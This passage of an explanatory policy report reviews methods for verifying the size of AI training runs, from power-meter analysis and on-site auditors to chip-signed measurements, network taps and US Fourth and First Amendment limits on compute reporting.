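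Rahman and Tajdari's method is the cheapest, but it suits a cloud company watching a tenant better than a government watching an owner. An owner controls the software that passes on the readings and could send false ones. The researchers say that when the owner is the one being checked, their results depend on hardware that prevents tampering. Their largest tests used eight GPUs. In the baseline test, about 3% of the jobs that weren't training set off a false alarm, which would be a nuisance at a company that runs thousands of jobs a day.

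Gargiulo and Kulp's probe belongs to the inspector, so the computers' owner can't fake its readings with software. The owner can still disguise the work, but each of the four disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by between 28% and 69%. The hardest to detect was a training method that changes only a small part of the model, mixed with decoy inference. The drawback of the probe is that someone has to attach one to each GPU under observation and make sure nobody interferes with it.

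A meter at the building's entrance would be much easier to install and guard. It would have to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so ordinary billing data are far too coarse. The rhythm also drifts when machines overheat or slow down. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a solution from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. Their software divides the readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, measures the strength of each frequency in each piece, and searches for a strong frequency that changes gradually from one piece to the next. When the rhythm drifted moderately, their method found all of the runs, while a simpler test for a fixed frequency found 23%.

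They then tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. The only one that worked well was to vary the amount of work in each step drastically. Its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the software still caught at least 87% of the runs when it combined a day's observations. The disguise also made training less efficient, and in a small experiment the developer needed 93% more compute to reach the same result.

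These results come from a simulation, and the researchers devised the inference part because they had no published model to use. Real buildings could be harder to interpret. Some inference jobs also follow a regular rhythm, and a developer could use batteries to smooth out its power use. It might install them for an innocent reason, since big swings in demand strain the electricity grid.

A more basic limitation is that an alarm for training doesn't measure how large a run is. The alarm is useful in a building where the owner has promised to do only inference, but frontier developers such as Google and Meta legally train models all the time, so an official needs to know the size of each run.

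### How much computing can a power meter miss?

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows why energy use is a poor measure of a training run's size. Every calculation needs some energy, but the amount per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the developer controls.

Suppose that a developer declares 100 units of work, and that honest work of this kind can take anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5 units of energy each. The inspector can't object to any total up to 150. The developer does the declared work as efficiently as possible, for 100, and has 50 left. If it can do hidden work in a cheaper number format for 0.5 each, it can hide another 100 units, as much as it declared. In general:

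maximum hidden operations = (D × (h − l) + U) ÷ c

Here D is the number of declared operations, h and l are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and c is the lowest energy per hidden operation. U is the uncertainty about the energy used by everything else, such as fans and idle chips. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free, which sets a second limit.

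Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on Nvidia A100s and expressed the hidden work as a percentage of the machine's full-speed capacity in the declared number format. In the worst case, an inspector using the meter couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of that capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. This upper limit is cautious, and a real schedule might not reach it, but a schedule they designed to match the expected energy hid at least 41%. When the inspector could also repeat the declared work under the same conditions, and other restrictions applied, the upper limit fell to 5.9%.

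If the same 5.9% applied to the newer chips at the one-gigawatt site, it would be enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 20 days. At 41%, the run would take three days. A power meter can therefore support other evidence about the size of a run, but it can't replace the developer's records.

### Auditors and evaluators in the building

An auditor can combine several of these methods without new hardware inside the chips. To check the example run at Google, the auditor might count a sample of the chips, add up the chip-hours in the scheduler's log, compare the total with the building's power use, and ask the engineers about anything that didn't fit. The auditor could then have part of the run repeated on a trusted cluster.

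It requires Google to open its buildings, logs and some of its code to an auditor. The result also depends on what the auditor is allowed to examine. The White House accord and the current laws and bills mostly concern safety practices and finished models rather than chip-hours. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that voluntary transparency commitments reach only as far as the companies allow.

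An auditing firm that Google hires and pays has a reason to keep Google happy. A government evaluator doesn't, but could come to depend on the company's expertise, as Egan and Heim warned. Governments have decades of experience managing that problem with bank examiners, but none with evaluators of training runs.

A resident evaluator could detect a large training run earlier and more easily than an auditor who visits once a year. At a site that can pass 10^26 FLOP in three days, an evaluator with live access to the scheduler could see a large reservation of chips before the run began. The evaluator could also recognise a single job that appears in the log as hundreds of pieces, which is hard to do months later from a list of project names.

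### Measurements signed by the chips

The most precise evidence would come from the accelerators. A chip could count its own operations, record which program it was running, and sign the record with a secret key that its owner couldn't copy. An inspector who trusted the key could trust the record, even if it had passed through the developer's computers. The chip might also sign a short mathematical fingerprint of the model at regular intervals, which would let an inspector link the chip-hours to a particular model without seeing its parameters.

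Some of the technology needed for such a check is already on sale. Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode that keeps a program's code and data secret from the owner of the machine, and it can prove to a remote user that the mode is on. But chipmakers developed such features to protect the user from the owner, and a developer training on its own computers is both. According to Kimpson and colleagues, the tamper-resistant circuits and trustworthy monitoring software that an inspector would need don't exist yet.

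Google's case is harder still because it designs the TPU, so an inspector who relied on a TPU's signed record would be trusting hardware designed by the company under inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing scans of finished chips with the published design, but this technique still needs research. They also warn that owners might have to replace existing chips that aren't secure enough.

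Inspectors could instead attach their own devices to the cables between chips. These *network taps* would copy some of the traffic, and a secure computer would check whether the traffic matched the declared work. Inspectors could add taps to existing clusters, whoever designed the chips, but manufacturers would first have to develop suitable ones. The strongest versions would also require changes to the hardware around the chips. Baker and colleagues think that, without much more research and testing, a determined developer could get round both the chip-based methods and the external devices.

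### What the US Constitution would still protect

American law might limit officials' power to check a training run. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) examines what happens when the government obtains information about AI developers through their cloud companies. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. Some of the limits Lu describes no longer apply when the records are the developer's own, while others remain or get stronger.

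**Usage records.** People generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. Lu concludes that a cloud company's figures on a customer's compute use are therefore probably unprotected, while encrypted code and data probably are protected. The government could use this argument to get records of Anthropic's chip-hours from Amazon, but not records of Google's own chip-hours, because Google hasn't given them to anyone.

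The same numbers have more legal protection when a developer supplies its own computing, though probably not enough to block a reporting law. Businesses already file compulsory reports on many subjects, and courts usually enforce demands for relevant company records that are not too burdensome. Surprise inspections are harder to defend in court. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police read hotels' guest registers on demand, because the hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. The Court makes exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, but inspectors could not count on the same treatment for AI unless it became one of them. An inspection law would be more likely to survive a challenge if it required a warrant or gave the developer time to object.

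A private company that searches its customers' files mainly to help the government can become a government agent, making its searches subject to the Fourth Amendment. Lu thinks a cloud company would risk this if a law required it to inspect customers' training data. The risk largely disappears when Google reports on its own work, but it could return if inspectors read the logs of a site where Google also hosts Anthropic, since some of those logs would concern a customer.

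Lu argues that forcing a cloud company to write software that breaks its customers' encryption would probably be compelled speech, because courts have treated computer code as a form of expression. Google can read its own files without breaking encryption, but it might make a similar argument against a law that required it to write monitoring software for its TPUs.

The First Amendment would directly limit what the government could require Google to report. Courts are more willing to accept a requirement to disclose commercial information if the information is factual and uncontroversial and the requirement is not unduly burdensome. Lu expects a requirement to report the time of a training run and the amount of compute to pass this test. A requirement to judge whether a model could help with malicious activities is more open to challenge, because the answer is partly a matter of opinion.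 A requirement to report only the number and type of chips, the dates and the total FLOP would therefore be the easiest to defend in court, and it would give an inspector the figures needed to start accounting for chip-hours.
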